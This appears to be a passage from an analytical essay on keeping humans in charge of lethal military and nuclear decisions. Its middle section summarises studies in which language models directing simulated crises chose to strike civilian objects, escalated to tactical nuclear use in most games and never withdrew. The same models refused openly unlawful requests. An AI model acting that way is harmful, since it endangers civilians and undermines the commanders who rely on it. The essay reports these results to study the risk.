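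Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, welcomed a line in the March draft of the UN text that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The line would prevent a government from blaming the software, but it doesn't specify which person is accountable. The need to hold someone accountable is a reason to keep people in charge even when the machine is more accurate. That person needs real authority over how the force uses the machine, but can still let it handle individual cases.

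### Deception and unfamiliar cases

The last argument is about ability:

1. A trained program is reliable only in cases that are similar enough to its training data.
2. War keeps producing other cases, and the enemy tries to create them.
3. People can often work out what is happening in such cases from their wider knowledge.
4. So people should decide them.

People also fail in unfamiliar cases, as the crew of the Vincennes did, and models improve. This is a good objection to the third premise, which claims only that people do better than machines in such cases, because that can change. Johnson bases the premise on people's ability to infer the best explanation of surprising facts, which he thinks machines lack. Current language models can propose such explanations, so his claim now needs testing task by task.

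Even if the average model became as good as the average analyst, headquarters that used the same model would share its mistakes. A decoy that fools one analyst in five will fool about four of 20 headquarters that judge independently. If all 20 use the same model, a decoy that fools the model will fool every headquarters. An enemy with a copy of the model can also practise until the decoy works. A force can reduce this risk by using several different models and sensors, so the risk is as much a reason to vary them as to leave the judgement with people.

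### Language models on legal limits and in crisis games

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 by having them direct countries through 90 simulated multi-turn crises in three regions. All three models chose to strike civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's 0.90. Drinkall also scored each action by the civilian casualties it would cause. The average score of the models' choices rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

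A different kind of test gave more reassuring results. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models with requests that openly violated the law of armed conflict, and most models refused. A model's refusal of such requests is therefore weak evidence of what it will choose when an unlawful strike is one of many options in a worsening crisis.

Models also differ in how readily they recommend escalation. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did.

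In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

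These results do not show that people would do better, because neither Drinkall nor Payne had officers play the same games. An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), compared 214 national security experts with OpenAI's models of the time in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected the two groups differently.

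The tests have other limits. Models, like people, may act differently in a game than they would in a real conflict. Drinkall used general-purpose models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are already out of date.

The differences between models matter more than the rates. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing an acceptable level of legal and moral risk. If headquarters replaces Llama 3.1 with Gemini 2.5 in a routine software update, every plan the software drafts may give civilian deaths a different weight, even though no commander decided on the change. This supports the argument about aims and losses more than the claim that people cope better with surprises.

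### Three decisions compared

Decisions differ as much as the systems that Wood and colleagues want to distinguish. Each of the four arguments varies greatly in strength depending on whether the decision concerns an incoming missile, a building or a nuclear attack.

| | Intercepting a missile | Striking a building | Using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims and losses | People can set the weights for one area and period | The weights depend on who is inside and what the strike would achieve | The survival of whole countries may be at stake |
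| Law | The target is military by nature | The target may be military only because of how the enemy uses it | Huge civilian harm makes lawful use very hard to justify |
| Answerability | The officer who set the rules or switched them on | The commander who approved, and those who configured the software | The head of state or government |
| Unfamiliar cases | Friendly aircraft and airliners that stray | Changes of use, disguise and old data | Almost every case |

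In the case of the missile that leaves a crew 8 seconds to respond, a person can meet the requirements of the first three arguments before the missile appears, by setting the rules and taking responsibility for them. The choice between a person and the machine then depends only on which performs better, and the machine performs better when there are only 8 seconds to act.

Speed also helps distinguish missiles from airliners. A missile at 1 kilometre per second travels at 3,600 kilometres an hour, about four times as fast as an airliner. One at 0.3 kilometres per second travels at 1,080 kilometres an hour, much closer to an airliner's speed, but it leaves the crew 50 seconds. A navy could therefore allow automatic fire at the fastest tracks and require approval for slower ones when there is time. A massed attack might force the captain to extend automatic fire to slow tracks. She would then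 be accepting a greater risk to airliners, and she should make that judgement knowingly.

A building is different because a barracks can become a school with little change to its outline. The person approving a strike must compare the harm expected there with the military advantage expected that day. She can't rely on a rule written earlier to settle this, unless the rule is so narrow that it covers only cases like those she has already judged. Lack of time is seldom a good reason to skip the comparison. An officer usually has minutes even when soldiers are under fire from a house, and planners can study a fixed building for weeks.

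Machines can still do much of the work behind that approval. If software recognises playgrounds or estimates casualties better than staff do, a headquarters should use it. It could even let the software block a strike until somebody resolves the warning, because the power to stop an attack doesn't include authority to kill anyone. A false warning might allow the launcher in the yard to fire again, so the commander would need the power to overrule the software and a duty to record why.

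The use of nuclear weapons is the clearest case for a human decision, mainly because it depends on a country's aims. A leader who receives a warning of attack has to decide whether killing perhaps millions of people would serve any purpose her country still has. She can plan for this but can't decide it in advance, because the answer depends on what the enemy has done, what it may do next and whether the war can still be stopped.

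There is also almost no real data for a program to learn from. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, on two days in 1945. Johnson points out in an article for CSIS that a program would have to learn from simulations how nuclear-armed rivals behave in a crisis. Warning systems also have a base-rate problem. Suppose a system raises one false alarm of a major attack every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any ten years is 1 per cent. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about one alarm in 101 is real.

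In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. He was right, but one good guess doesn't show that people are generally better at this than software. A program could use the same reasoning if its designers thought of it. If software became better than any officer at spotting false alarms, a country should want its leaders to have that analysis, though they would still have to decide what to do about a real attack.

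The best argument for automation here is that automatic retaliation would help deter an enemy who hopes to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. Lowther and McGiffin made a version of this argument in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). The need is weakest for countries with missile submarines at sea, because these can survive a first strike and retaliate hours or days later. Such a country loses little by waiting, while an automatic response to a false alarm would start the war that the system was meant to prevent. A country with only a few missiles, all in known locations, has a stronger reason to automate, so making its forces harder to destroy may do more to keep people in control than a promise would.

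In 2022 the United States, Britain and France publicly committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. The following month, the defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia has made no equally explicit public commitment.

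None of these commitments provides for inspections, and a foreign government could hardly check the software in another country's command bunkers. The American, British and French wording also covers the information behind a decision, so it bears on early warning, whereas the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. A country could keep to that statement and still let a program choose which radar tracks its president hears about in the few minutes before a decision.
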